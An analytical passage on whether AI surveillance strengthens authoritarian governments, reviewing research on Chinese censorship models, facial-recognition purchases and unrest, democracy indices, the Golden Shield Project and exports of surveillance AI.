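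Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace made a similar argument in Foreign Affairs in 2022. They were answering the historian Yuval Harari, who had suggested that concentrating all information in one place, a handicap for twentieth-century dictators, might become an advantage with AI. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) recalls their reply that officials whose careers depend on the numbers will manipulate them, and that machine learning is very unlikely to fix a political problem. They also expected biased systems to do more damage under dictators. If police search one district more often, they record more offences there, and a model that learns from those records sends the police back. In a democracy a journalist or a court may expose the error, but a dictatorship has far fewer people who can safely point it out.

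Farrell describes that article's arguments as plausible but unproven, and credits the political scientist Eddie Yang with testing a closely related one. A censorship model is trained on examples of sensitive posts. People who fear punishment write few of them, so there is little training data, and in a crisis they suddenly write things unlike anything in it. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang reports that AI censorship becomes less accurate as repression increases, especially during political crises. He calls this the *authoritarian data problem*.

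According to Farrell, Yang scored 10 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo with a political sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. Giving a model more of the same censored material barely helped it, but giving it uncensored posts that Chinese speakers had written on Twitter improved its accuracy significantly. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) likewise says that data from democracies are valuable to AI that authoritarian governments use for repression.

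Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, is more skeptical of this remedy. He argues that the coded language on Chinese platforms differs from what people write abroad, and that studies have found foreign data isn't enough to make up for the bias in domestic data. The two accounts could both be right if foreign posts reduce the bias without eliminating it. Even so, Law advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write plainly, so that censors can't collect their code words.

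Yang tested the censorship of posts, which is easier than predicting who will protest because the post already exists. Repression probably damages the data for both tasks, but not equally, because people can keep their opinions to themselves more easily than they can stop travelling or paying bills. A system that relies on travel and payment records would depend less on what people dare to write, but it would also have less direct evidence of what they think.

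Rulers could use AI against dishonest officials. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, points out that software can detect a change in an official's spending or meetings without informants, who have interests of their own. He and the security researcher Bruce Schneier think AI might solve rulers' problems with their staff in two ways, by monitoring them like this or by replacing them. But officials can resist. Gunitsky cites a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which flagged some 8,700 officials before the authorities rolled it back under pressure from officials.

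### Starting from people the state already knows

A government can do a lot of damage without predicting anything. After Nikolay Glukhin demonstrated alone in 2019, the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified him. Nobody had to predict his opinions, because he had displayed them. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well for confirming a suspect's identity, but they say the difference between this and mass prediction is "of kind".

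Like predicting dissent, face matching needs a threshold, and it produces false positives when cameras scan a crowd for a few wanted people. But an officer can check a match within minutes by asking for an identity card, whereas no document proves that someone will protest next month.

Prediction is also easier when the police already know some opponents. Suppose they look only at 1,000 close contacts of known activists, and 100 of those contacts are opponents. The same system, for which about 1% of flags were correct in the whole population, would now flag 99 opponents and nine harmless people, so 92% of its flags would be correct. A competent security service would therefore start with the people around its existing suspects rather than scan everyone.

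Prediction based on links to known activists would miss people who have no such links. Anastasopoulos and Lian make this point about the 2022 protests in China, where a system designed to identify individuals worked poorly against a mass response to a shared grievance. A government can therefore be good at breaking up organisations and still be surprised by a crowd of strangers. In Svolik's account, this is when dictators turn to their armies.

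### Checking the flags

False flags matter less if checking them takes little work. Checking the 10,098 names in the invented country for an hour each would keep six full-time officers busy for a year. For all of China's internet users, the same system would need around 6,000 officers, which a large state can afford. But if it scanned people every day and flagged different ones each time, it would need more than two million. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect human checking to become such a bottleneck. An hour also seems too little time to work out a stranger's intentions.

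AI could do the checking instead. If a second system were also right 99% of the time, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first system's, it would flag 98 of the 99 opponents and only 100 of the 9,999 harmless people. Together, the two systems would match a single system that was much more accurate than either. But their mistakes would probably be related, because both systems would probably learn from the same censored posts and the same officials' reports. If the first system flagged a man for his odd sense of humour, the second might well flag him too.

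Experts on Chinese censorship disagree about how much work AI will save. In an interview with the political scientist Rory Truex, *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Molly Roberts said that a government could use machines to sift its information faster and rely less on staff who have their own motives. Jennifer Pan replied that the same models also produce large amounts of new material, so nobody knows whether sifting will become cheaper overall. Law finds it unclear whether AI has reduced what China spends on keeping order. A Taiwanese research institute estimated that spending at about 1.33 trillion yuan for 2019, more than the official military budget, but the estimate predates the current generation of models and can't show whether they have reduced spending.

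### Fear works with inaccurate systems

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison, the panopticon, in which one guard could watch any inmate at any time. Inmates would behave because they could never tell whether he was watching. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that governments get similar obedience by exaggerating what AI can do, which they call a "panopticon bluff". Harrison and Wisniak (2026), in *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression*, argue that facial recognition keeps people away from protests, although they acknowledge that such abuses are very hard to document.

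The government may not need to bluff. In the invented country, 99% of the flags are wrong, yet a citizen who joins the opposition raises her chance of being flagged from 1% to 99%. If every flag leads to punishment, she has a strong reason not to join. Deterrence depends on how much her own behaviour changes her risk, while the share of flags that are correct matters to a police officer working from a list of names.

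Punishing everyone on the list is difficult. If the state could imprison only 100 of the 10,098 people and chose them at random, an opponent's risk would fall to about 1%, which may not frighten a determined activist. Penalties that are easier to impose, such as closing an account or refusing a train ticket, could reach everyone on the list, so inaccurate systems probably deter best when the punishment is mild and automatic.

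Anastasopoulos and Lian think the fear will fade as people see the systems fail. Fear also makes rulers overconfident, because people who hide their anger produce data that look like contentment. Farrell traces this to an old dilemma, that rulers want both to silence their critics and to know what the public thinks, which is why some run secret opinion polls. LFC, a commenter on his post, objected that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 without especially good information of this sort, relying on informants and reports from local officials. *AI-tocracy*, by the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues, also suggests that surveillance can work despite its errors, since it links purchases of facial recognition to less unrest afterwards.

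A ruler may also decide that the errors are worth it. Acting on every flag in the invented country means punishing 101 harmless people for each opponent. Most democratic leaders could not stay in office after doing that, but a dictator who expects to be killed if the opposition wins might accept it, especially if the victims can't organise or he doesn't need their group's support. Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that grievances accumulate. The Chinese protests of 2022 support them, but by then the government had imposed its Covid rules for nearly three years, and it survived the protests.

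### Errors and who holds power

All this fits the ordinary-politics reading fairly well. Officials distort the data, citizens evade the software and governments change the settings when people get angry, much as they did with earlier methods of control. It also means a ruler can't yet rely on AI to prevent the large protests that he needs soldiers to suppress. In Iran, where street cameras had failed to make women obey the dress code, the government put down the uprising of January 2026 with live ammunition and foreign militias. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (October 2026), by Jie (Jason) Lian, discusses this dependence on enforcers. According to the summary on Lian's Journal of Democracy author page, a regime's henchmen can still shirk, defect or disobey.

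However, a ruler could rule through AI without accurately predicting dissent across the whole population. His most dangerous opponents are often the officers and officials around him, and the base-rate problem is much smaller among them. If 500 of 10,000 officials were disloyal, the same 99% system would flag 495 of them and 95 loyal ones, so 84% of its flags would be correct. The state also has their names, salaries and work messages on file. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, warns that autocrats will use AI to root out bureaucrats who leak, stall and refuse to cooperate. Such people are among the main checks on a would-be dictator, so surveillance inside the state is stronger evidence for rule through AI than cameras in the street. In the case of Zero Trust, though, officials were still strong enough to resist.

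Inaccuracy doesn't prevent AI control, because a system that makes many mistakes can still determine what a government does if nobody can check it. Niu (2026) draws on the history of imperial China to describe *chancellorization*, in which rulers keep formal authority while real governing power moves to the systems that filter what they learn. Niu also argues that AI can make failures less visible to the public even when they are no less likely. For example, wrongful flags would be harder for the public to notice if the only record of them were another system's report that they were sound.

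Sources disagree about whether people still check the flags. *Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism* (Friend, Reid and colleagues, 2025) lists the absence of a human in the loop among the common features of face recognition networks, automated censorship and "pre-crime" software. But Law reports that human censors in China still make the final judgment in ambiguous cases, and *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) also stresses China's reliance on human intermediaries. Leaked files analysed by the research group InterSecLab describe how analysts use the surveillance systems that China exports: they review the alerts, adjust the sensitivity and decide what to do next. Those analysts can still overrule the software, but they could lose that power without any change in the law if a second AI system reviewed the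 alerts and they saw only its summary.

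## Democratic decline and the spread of AI surveillance across countries

If AI surveillance is already weakening democracy, countries should have become less democratic as they adopted it. Three annual indices track democratic decline, and a few researchers have tried to count the governments that use AI surveillance. Comparing the indices with these counts can test some claims about causes.

### What the indices measure

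Freedom House, an American research and advocacy group, scores each country out of 100, with up to 40 points for political rights, such as fair elections, and 60 for civil liberties. In its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), 54 countries lost points during 2025 and 35 gained them. It was the twentieth year in a row in which declines outnumbered gains. Guinea-Bissau fell furthest, by 8 points, after armed men stormed its election commission and destroyed ballots during a coup.

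For the Varieties of Democracy project, or V-Dem, at the University of Gothenburg, more than 4,200 scholars and other experts rate particular features of a country's politics. A statistical model combines their ratings and estimates the uncertainty. V-Dem's liberal democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, free expression, courts, legislatures and equality before the law. To find countries in decline, the researchers look for a run of small yearly falls in the narrower electoral index that add up to more than 0.1. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 such "autocratizing" countries, home to 41% of the world's people, and 18 that are becoming more democratic.

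Freedom House also publishes Freedom on the Net, which scores internet freedom out of 100 using 21 questions. The newest edition, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), reports a sixteenth consecutive year of decline, with 16 of 38 countries getting worse and eight getting better between June 2025 and May 2026. The previous edition, *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson and Baker, 2025), found 28 of 72 countries getting worse. The lower count in 2026 does not indicate improvement, because Freedom House paused its coverage of 34 countries between the two editions. According to Tech Policy Press' *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year*, Freedom House had also lost government funding before the 2025 edition and ended its longstanding contracts with researchers. Some differences between recent and older scores may therefore come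 from changes in how the organisation produces them.

| Index | Countries declining | Countries improving | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom in the World 2026 | 54 of 195, in one year | 35 | 81 out of 100, down 3 |
| Democracy Report 2026 | 44 of 179, over several years | 18 | 0.57 out of 1, down 0.18 |
| Freedom on the Net 2026 | 16 of 38, in one year | 8 | 73 out of 100, unchanged |

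The indices differ widely on how far democracy in the United States declined in 2025. The country lost about 4% of its Freedom House score and 24% of its V-Dem score, falling from 20th to 51st in V-Dem's ranking. Freedom House still rates it Free, while V-Dem no longer classes it as a liberal democracy. Both point mainly to political causes: a weak Congress, a president who claims more power to act alone, and pressure on speech. V-Dem's rating of the legislature's checks on the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, more than any other component.

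V-Dem's experts reassess the quality of elections only in election years, so the election part of the American score for 2025 still reflects the 2024 vote. If the expanded SAVE system wrongly removes citizens from the voter rolls, that part of the score can't show this until after the November 2026 midterms.

### How large the decline is

Nord and colleagues write that democracy for the average person is back at its 1978 level. This average weights countries by population, so India and the United States have a large effect on it. If every country counts equally, the average is back only to its 1995 level and has fallen 10% from its peak. They defend weighting by population by arguing that democracy is rule by the people, and that gains in the Seychelles do not make up for losses in India.

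In a commentary printed in the same report, four of the five principal investigators who lead V-Dem defend the data but call some of the report's conclusions overstated. They prefer to weight countries equally. By that measure, the world average on the liberal democracy index slipped from 0.374 to 0.372 in 2025. That year, 175 of 179 countries showed no statistically significant change. The four also find that most countries did not change significantly between 2015 and 2025, though among those that did, more declined than improved.

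Andrew Little and Anne Meng raised a more basic objection in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). The apparent decline may reflect changes in experts' standards more than changes in the countries they rate. After years of news about backsliding, experts may mark down behaviour they would once have overlooked. Little and Meng therefore collected indicators that require little judgment, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. They accept that leaders may have turned to subtler methods that such indicators would miss, but argue that existing evidence doesn't establish this.

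V-Dem researchers led by Carl Henrik Knutsen replied that these indicators cover only part of democracy and are less objective than they look. They also tested their own data for growing pessimism among the experts and found little sign of it. Their point about coverage is strong, because a president who has jailed newspaper editors can still lose an election, and his defeat would count as evidence of a healthy democracy.

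Both sides' data would fit a real decline in democracy that is smaller than headlines suggest, though their conclusions are harder to reconcile. The four principal investigators find that the recent global decline does not come from worse elections in the countries that hold them, which is roughly what Little and Meng would expect. The most widespread losses are in freedom of expression, which Nord and colleagues find worse than ten years earlier in 44 countries and better in 11. Self-censorship in particular is hard to measure without asking someone who knows the country.

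This makes the effects of AI surveillance hard to study. People who think the state is watching them probably start saying less long before a government cancels an election. Measures based on election results would not show this damage, and the expert ratings that might show it are disputed.

### Which came first

Facial recognition became accurate enough for wide use in the mid-2010s, when developers began training large neural networks to recognize faces. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, reached the general public with ChatGPT in November 2022.

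On most measures, democratic decline started before the spread of AI surveillance. Freedom House has recorded more losses than gains every year since 2006. V-Dem's world average for democracy peaked in 2000 when countries are weighted by the size of their economies, in 2003 when weighted by population and in 2012 when weighted equally. The number of autocratizing countries rose from 12 in 2005 to 28 in 2015 and a record 50 in 2021. Freedom on the Net doesn't show when the decline began, because it has found a decline in each of its 16 years.

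So neither technology can have started the decline, and language models arrived only after the record year. This is good evidence for the ordinary-politics reading, that the decline has other causes. Freedom House attributes it to armed conflict, coups, attacks on institutions by elected leaders, and harsher repression by authoritarian governments. Soldiers have overthrown governments in nine African countries since 2019, and coups like these don't require facial recognition.

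The dates are less decisive for facial recognition than for language models. Nord and colleagues date the start of eight of the 44 current declines to before 2015, 28 to between 2015 and 2022, and eight to the years since. Most therefore began while facial recognition was spreading. The list favours recent cases because declines drop off it when they end, as Russia's and Türkiye's did once their leaders had built stable autocracies. But the number of declining countries also rose sharply between 2015 and 2021, so facial recognition could have added to a decline that it did not start. Many other things changed in those years too, and the dates alone can't separate their effects from those of facial recognition.

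The total fell from 50 to 44 after language models became common, but any damage that governments are now doing with these models may not show up for years. V-Dem's method is slow to detect a decline because a country joins the list only after its losses have added up. Ten countries joined this year, and V-Dem dates the start of Croatia's decline to 2012.

The dates are also little evidence about the outcome, because neither AI reading requires AI to have started the decline. An elected leader might take over the courts and television stations by familiar means, and only then buy software that monitors the civil service for disloyalty. Her country's decline would have begun years before the software arrived, but the software might still prevent her successors from reversing it. An early start is about as likely if AI entrenches the decline this way as it is under ordinary politics, so it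 barely changes the odds between the two explanations.

### Counting the governments that use AI surveillance

Steven Feldstein published the best-known count, the AI Global Surveillance Index, with the Carnegie Endowment in 2019. He searched news reports, company documents and other public sources, mostly from 2017 to 2019, for government use of AI surveillance in 176 countries, and found it in at least 75. Of these, 64 used facial recognition, 56 had "safe city" platforms, which connect cameras and sensors to a control room, and 52 used data analysis to direct their police. Many countries used more than one of these. The figure of 56 countries that also circulates covers only those with safe-city platforms.

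Feldstein found AI surveillance in 51% of liberal democracies and 37% of closed autocracies, which hold no multiparty elections for the top office. Wealth probably explains much of this gap, since rich countries can afford more equipment and are more often democratic. Whatever the reason, a government's use of AI surveillance in 2019 was not a sign that it was a dictatorship.

The index records whether a government has the technology, but not how much the government uses it or whether that use is lawful. A British port trial that produced two alerts would therefore count as much as a Chinese city full of cameras. Feldstein's 2022 update, the AI and Big Data Global Surveillance Index, covers 179 countries and also includes social media monitoring. Once nearly every government has some AI surveillance, its presence alone can't explain why some democracies decline and others don't.

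The Digital Society Project, which is linked to V-Dem, surveys experts on how far each government monitors social media, filters websites and shuts down the internet. The answers distinguish heavy from light use of these tools, although they too depend on expert judgment. Neither source records how many police officers or informers a government has been able to dismiss.

New ways of identifying people are also spreading for reasons that have little to do with repression. By June 2026, policymakers in 10 of the 38 countries that Vesteinsson covers had proposed, passed or implemented age checks for social media or other non-pornographic content. Some platforms estimate a user's age by analysing a photo of their face. Australia introduced the world's first ban on accounts for under-16s to protect children, though 85% of the under-16s in one early survey said they still used social media. A Turkish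 bill would run the checks through a government identity portal, which would tie every account to a real name in a country that regularly jails people for what they post.

### Whether digital repression keeps rulers in power

*The Digital Dictators* (2020), by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, is the best-known cross-country study of digital repression and regime survival. It combines V-Dem's ratings of digital repression with data on protests and on the collapse of dictatorships. Between 2000 and 2017, 37 of the 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year collapsed. The survivors had used significantly more digital repression, on average, than those that fell. Dictatorships that relied on digital repression also faced a lower risk of protest.

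They also point out that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000, and has lasted nearly 25 since then. This comparison is weak evidence about technology because the end of the Cold War removed many fragile dictatorships. In 1992, a record 73 countries were becoming more democratic by V-Dem's count. Regardless of the internet's effects, the dictatorships that remained in 2000 were probably sturdier than average.

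The comparison between survivors and casualties has a similar problem, because rich and well-organised dictatorships can afford more digital repression and might have survived without it. In a hypothetical group of 100 dictatorships, 40 of the 50 rich ones rely heavily on digital tools, but only ten of the 50 poor ones do. If the tools have no effect, and 20% of the rich dictatorships and 60% of the poor ones collapse, then 14 of the 50 heavy users collapse (28%), compared with 26 of the other 50 (52%), so the tools would appear to cut the risk almost in half.

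Researchers can measure national income and adjust for it, but the competence of a security service is harder to adjust for. A competent service would adopt new tools early, and would keep its ruler in office even without them. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since a ruler who survives has more years to build a surveillance system. Experts who see a dictator survive may infer that his surveillance is good. These problems would make digital repression look more effective than it is, but the opposite bias is also possible, because some rulers may turn to digital repression because they expect to fall.

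The study's data end in 2017 and cover website filtering, internet shutdowns and social media monitoring, much of which needs no machine learning. They can support the claim that digital repression in general goes together with longer rule, but they provide little evidence about the AI surveillance that governments have bought since then.

Another of its findings is that dictatorships that increased digital repression also tended to increase torture and the killing of opponents. Up to 2017, digital tools seem to have helped violent enforcers more often than they replaced them. Iran still fits this pattern. Vesteinsson describes a near-total, 20-day internet shutdown in January 2026, while security forces killed thousands of people and imprisoned around 50,000. After the United States and Israel attacked in February, the government cut most Iranians off for about 88 days, the longest national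 shutdown that Freedom on the Net has recorded. The government would have less reason to disconnect almost everyone if it could reliably identify its opponents.

### Whether decline is becoming harder to reverse

On the rule-through-AI reading, countries will find it harder to recover from democratic decline once a government relies on AI instead of people. So far, recovery has been common. Nord and colleagues estimate that countries have reversed roughly 70% of the declines in the current worldwide wave. Voters were often decisive, and most reversals came around the end of the first electoral cycle. The government of Mauritius had censored the media and wiretapped people but still lost the 2024 election. Mauritius has since made the largest gain of the ten countries now recovering from a decline.

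Bangladesh's prime minister Sheikh Hasina relied on extensive censorship and surveillance for over a decade, until a mass uprising drove her out in August 2024. The country has since made the largest gain in Freedom on the Net two years in a row. V-Dem nevertheless downgraded it to a closed autocracy for 2025, presumably because an unelected interim government was in office until the election of February 2026. That government also used some of Hasina's methods against her supporters. More than 280 journalists faced politicised charges in May 2026, according to Vesteinsson.

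These recoveries show that surveillance does not always keep a government in power, but they are weaker evidence about AI, because wiretaps and internet shutdowns still need officials to order them and technicians to carry them out. China has far more AI surveillance, but it was a one-party state for decades before it had any, so its experience can't show whether surveillance on that scale would stop a declining democracy from recovering.

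The number of countries becoming more democratic had fallen to 18 by 2012, before facial recognition was common, and has stayed between about 18 and 20 since. The number of countries in decline has grown, so there are more that could recover. The number becoming more democratic could have stayed flat because AI is making recovery harder, but it could also be because many of the declines are too recent to have reversed. A fair test would compare countries that had declined equally far and were equally rich, but differed in how much their governments relied on AI. Only ten recoveries are in progress, which is too few for this comparison.

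## Statistical studies of surveillance, protest and public spending

Countries differ in so many ways that comparisons between them can't easily isolate the effects of surveillance. Local governments within one country have more in common. China has hundreds of them under a single ruling party, and they bought surveillance technology at different times and in different amounts, so researchers can compare later outcomes.

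### What police bought after unrest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied purchases of facial recognition in China's prefectures, the level of government between counties and provinces. They measured unrest with GDELT, a database of events extracted automatically from news reports. It contains 9,267 episodes of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter were protests. The rest were demands, such as for a change of leadership, and threats, such as to boycott.

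For data on purchases, the researchers searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found about 28,000 between facial recognition companies and the police or other security bodies. One 2018 contract required a company to supply police in Heilongjiang province with a system covering at least 30 million people.

Prefectures bought more of this technology in the quarter after unrest. Beraja and colleagues found that when unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely values spread around their average), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. This means that some 18 extra episodes of unrest were followed by roughly 0.7 extra contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts per prefecture each quarter. The average number of episodes was 2.4, so 18 is a large increase, and a single small protest would hardly have affected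 what the police bought.

The timing suggests that the police were reacting to unrest. Purchases were only slightly higher just before it, rose most in the following quarter and then fell back.

### Why weather helps

A booming city may have both more labour disputes and a bigger police budget. Police purchases could then rise after protests even if the protests didn't cause the increase. The ideal test would be to start protests in randomly chosen cities. Researchers can't do that, but they can use weather as a partial substitute, because thunderstorms can discourage protests and don't depend on the police budget.

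Weather can help show whether protests lead police to buy more facial recognition. In a week when workers across China are protesting, people may gather in a dry city but stay home in a similar city where it pours. If police in the dry city then buy more facial recognition than police in the rainy one, the protest is the likely reason, since little else set the two cities apart that week. Economists call the weather an *instrument* here, meaning something that changes the suspected cause but should affect the outcome only through that cause.

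Beraja and colleagues used an algorithm to choose, from 18 kinds of weather measurement, the combinations that best predicted unrest. This left them less room to pick the ones that suited their argument. Using only the unrest predicted this way, they estimated an effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, larger than the simpler estimate of 0.2. But the algorithm divides the data at random, and over 100 divisions the median estimate was 0.24, so the real effect may be close to 0.2.

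The method also isolates the effect of protests less well than the example of the two cities does. Weather alone did not predict local unrest well, so the algorithm also used whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. If police in the rainy south tended to receive more money when unrest was widespread across China, the method would wrongly attribute their purchases to local protests. Storms can also affect police spending directly, for instance by wrecking cameras that the police then replace. Beraja and colleagues adjusted for local income and government revenue, which rules out some of these other explanations but not all.

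### Whether the purchases worked

Police buy surveillance where they expect unrest, so a prefecture with a lot of surveillance may have more unrest even if surveillance reduces it. Beraja and colleagues therefore asked whether, when the weather and events elsewhere favoured unrest, it rose less in prefectures whose police already had more facial recognition.

They found that it did. An increase of one standard deviation in past purchases cut the effect of favourable conditions by about a quarter, so conditions that would otherwise have brought eight extra episodes would have brought about six. The margin of error is wide, ranging from almost no reduction to about a half.

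Where police had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, the effect of favourable conditions on unrest fell by at least half. Cameras without facial recognition did not reduce unrest. However, under average conditions, prefectures with more of both technologies had more unrest than others, perhaps because the police had equipped the places they were most worried about.

Prefectures that buy AI may have more capable governments, which could prevent unrest in other ways. To check this, Beraja and colleagues looked at AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals, schools and banks. These purchases had no clear effect on unrest. This supports their case, but the margins of error for the two kinds of purchase overlap, so the difference in their estimated effects could partly be due to chance. They also found that neither past unrest nor police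 hiring accounted for the result.

A harder problem is that GDELT includes only unrest that reaches the news. If police with facial recognition also became better at keeping protests out of the news, the count would fall even if people protested just as much. Beraja and colleagues answer that Chinese censors generally leave reports of local unrest alone, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. They also found that their counts closely matched figures from Radio Free Asia. This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't address whether some protesters moved to a neighbouring prefecture with fewer cameras.

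If the result holds, local police can use AI to contain unrest without predicting dissent across a whole population, which Anastasopoulos and Lian think will remain infeasible. Police can identify people who have already turned up to protest, and others may stay at home for fear of being identified too. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. Every prefecture they studied was under one-party rule before the first contract, so their results can be evidence that AI strengthens an existing dictatorship, but not that it creates one.

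### Fewer patrol officers

A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of their recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is probably the paper's most important result for the rule-through-AI reading, because it concerns the people a government needs. Patrol officers who face a crowd can decide to let it pass. A desk officer with good software can watch streets that would otherwise need many patrols, and may never meet the people he reports.

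Still, a force that hires fewer people can keep growing for years, and the average prefecture hired only about 59 police officers a year to begin with. The finding also concerns everyday policing and provides no evidence about the army, which dictators call in when a crowd becomes too large for the police.

This evidence is even less informative about control by AI systems. Officials chose to buy the software, and the contracts don't show whether desk officers investigate matches before approving them, how often they reject one, or whether anyone would punish them for doing so.

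### How police contracts improve the technology

Police contracts also provide AI firms with data. A company that runs facial recognition for a city may be able to train its software on footage from the city's street cameras, then apply the improvements to products for shops or banks. In this way, political unrest could lead to better commercial AI.

Beraja and colleagues followed firms that won their first government contract from a security agency in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Over the next two years, these firms produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Around five of the ten were for commercial customers and three or four for governments. Before the contract, the firms had not been growing unusually fast.

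Any government contract might help a firm, so the study also compared these firms with others whose first contracts came from non-security bodies in places with similar levels of unrest. The security contracts led to four to ten more products, depending on the method, although one of the lower estimates is too imprecise to rule out zero. Firms with security contracts were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting, but that estimate gives extra weight to firms with many subsidiaries. Only 1% of the firms that had won a security contract after unrest exported anything between 2014 and 2021.

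Together these results suggest a feedback loop in which unrest leads officials to buy AI, and the purchases reduce unrest and fund better AI, giving officials more reason to buy it. Nobody has to plan this, because the police want less unrest and the firms want customers. Competition drives automation in a similar way in Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment. But Chinese officials have to sign a new contract for each purchase, so they could still stop buying.

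The evidence for the loop is also incomplete. Beraja and colleagues tested its parts separately, and did not show that software developed by firms after protests in one city later reduced protests in another. They counted software products but did not measure their quality, and acknowledge that most were small improvements. They found no sign that the contracts harmed other facial recognition firms, but could not tell whether money and engineers had moved away from other kinds of AI. Such a loop is also not unique to dictatorships. Beraja and colleagues compare it to DARPA, the American military research agency whose projects led to the internet.

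### Surveillance and public spending

Rulers might spend less on their people if AI makes them less dependent on them. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, looked for this effect in Chinese counties. In Xu's theory, a dictator can't tell who the radicals are because people hide their opinions, so he pays for schools and welfare that make everyone a little more content. With better information, he can arrest the radicals and save much of the money.

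In a hypothetical county with 1,000 discontented residents, 20 would organise a protest and the other 980 would join only if they were angry enough. Building a clinic would cost five million yuan and keep the 980 at home. Detaining the 20 organisers would cost one million, but the police don't know who they are. Once a surveillance system identifies them, the county leader can prevent the protest for a fifth of the price of the clinic, so the clinic isn't built.

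Xu tested this using China's Golden Shield Project. In its first phase, which the first places completed by 2005, the police built population databases and put identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a blacklist of petitioners bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop that person from leaving. The second phase added street cameras, and later facial recognition.

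Xu compared changes in spending and arrests between counties that already had a surveillance system and counties that did not. If security spending rose by 30% in the first group and 20% in the second, this method would attribute ten percentage points to surveillance. It assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

Xu found that surveillance increased arrests of political activists and spending on the police, prosecutors and courts. It reduced welfare provision, agricultural investment and other public goods. Xu argues that citizens of a dictatorship are worse off when it has better information about them.

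The evidence on arrests comes from a stronger design than the evidence on budgets. Camera systems reached about 660 counties in three waves between 2008 and 2012, spread across every province, and past political arrests did not predict which counties got them early. The arrest data come from a US congressional commission's list of political prisoners. After removing incomplete entries, Xu had 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017. Counties averaged about 1.5 detentions over the whole period, but one had 256, so a few places could strongly influence the result.

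For budgets, Xu relied on some 40 prefectures that had won government awards for completing the first phase well. These prefectures may differ from the rest in other ways, and the spending data stop in 2007, only two years after completion. China also abolished its agricultural tax in 2006, which affected rural budgets more than urban ones. Xu used several methods to make the groups more comparable, including matching counties with similar ones and adjusting for the previous year's outcome, but some relevant differences may remain.

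Even if the estimates are right, they support a narrower claim than the one about dependence. County leaders needed their residents' labour and taxes as much as before, but they could now find troublemakers without having to please everyone else. Xu's results are therefore evidence that rulers provide less for their people when they fear them less. The data cannot show whether rulers also provide less when they no longer need workers or taxpayers, because no county in China was in that position.

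Another, simpler explanation for the cuts is that officers had to follow up the alerts that surveillance systems produced. County budgets were fixed, so if this work cost more, the money had to come from somewhere else. Residents would still lose out, but because surveillance created work for the police rather than because it made welfare unnecessary.

Xu's finding that security spending rose is compatible with Beraja and colleagues' finding that police hiring fell, because spending can rise while hiring falls and the two studies examined different technologies. The first phase of the Golden Shield mostly checked identity numbers and searched for keywords, which gave officers more people to stop. Facial recognition may have replaced some of the officers who used to keep watch. Surveillance could therefore have increased the need for police at first and reduced it later, though neither study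 followed the same police forces through both periods.

### Sales to other governments

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) used company announcements and news reports to identify 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 sales, ahead of the United States with 215.

Strong democracies, which are richer on average, made an average of 18 deals each to buy surveillance AI, compared with 8.5 for dictatorships and weak democracies. When Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robots and drones, they found that China sold it disproportionately to dictatorships and weak democracies, while the United States did not. The gap for China was about 22 percentage points in the chance that a country bought any.

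Dictatorships and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a deal that year was seven to ten percentage points higher, although the margin of error on the lowest estimate includes zero. Strong democracies did not buy more in such years, and neither group bought noticeably more of other advanced technologies from China. Purchases of Chinese weapons, however, rose with unrest in a similar way. The ordinary-politics reading can easily explain this, since frightened governments have long bought what might help them survive.

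Beraja and colleagues found that dictatorships and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also saw their elections become less free and fair. Strong democracies that bought it showed no such decline. The researchers found a similar though less certain decline where dictatorships and weak democracies had bought American systems. They do not conclude that the technology caused these declines, because a government that is becoming more repressive may buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time, without either causing the other.

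They also found that one of the 21 dictatorships and weak democracies that imported a lot of AI during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported little. If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 11% of the time. Even a larger sample would not show whether the heavy importers had more determined rulers.

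### Effects in the countries that buy

A separate study, *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025), comes closer to measuring what happens after the equipment arrives. It examines whether governments that receive technology from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, do more to monitor people online, block websites, shut down the internet or punish users for what they post. It compares each recipient country with other countries that had previously followed a similar course, and checks whether the recipient then diverges from them.

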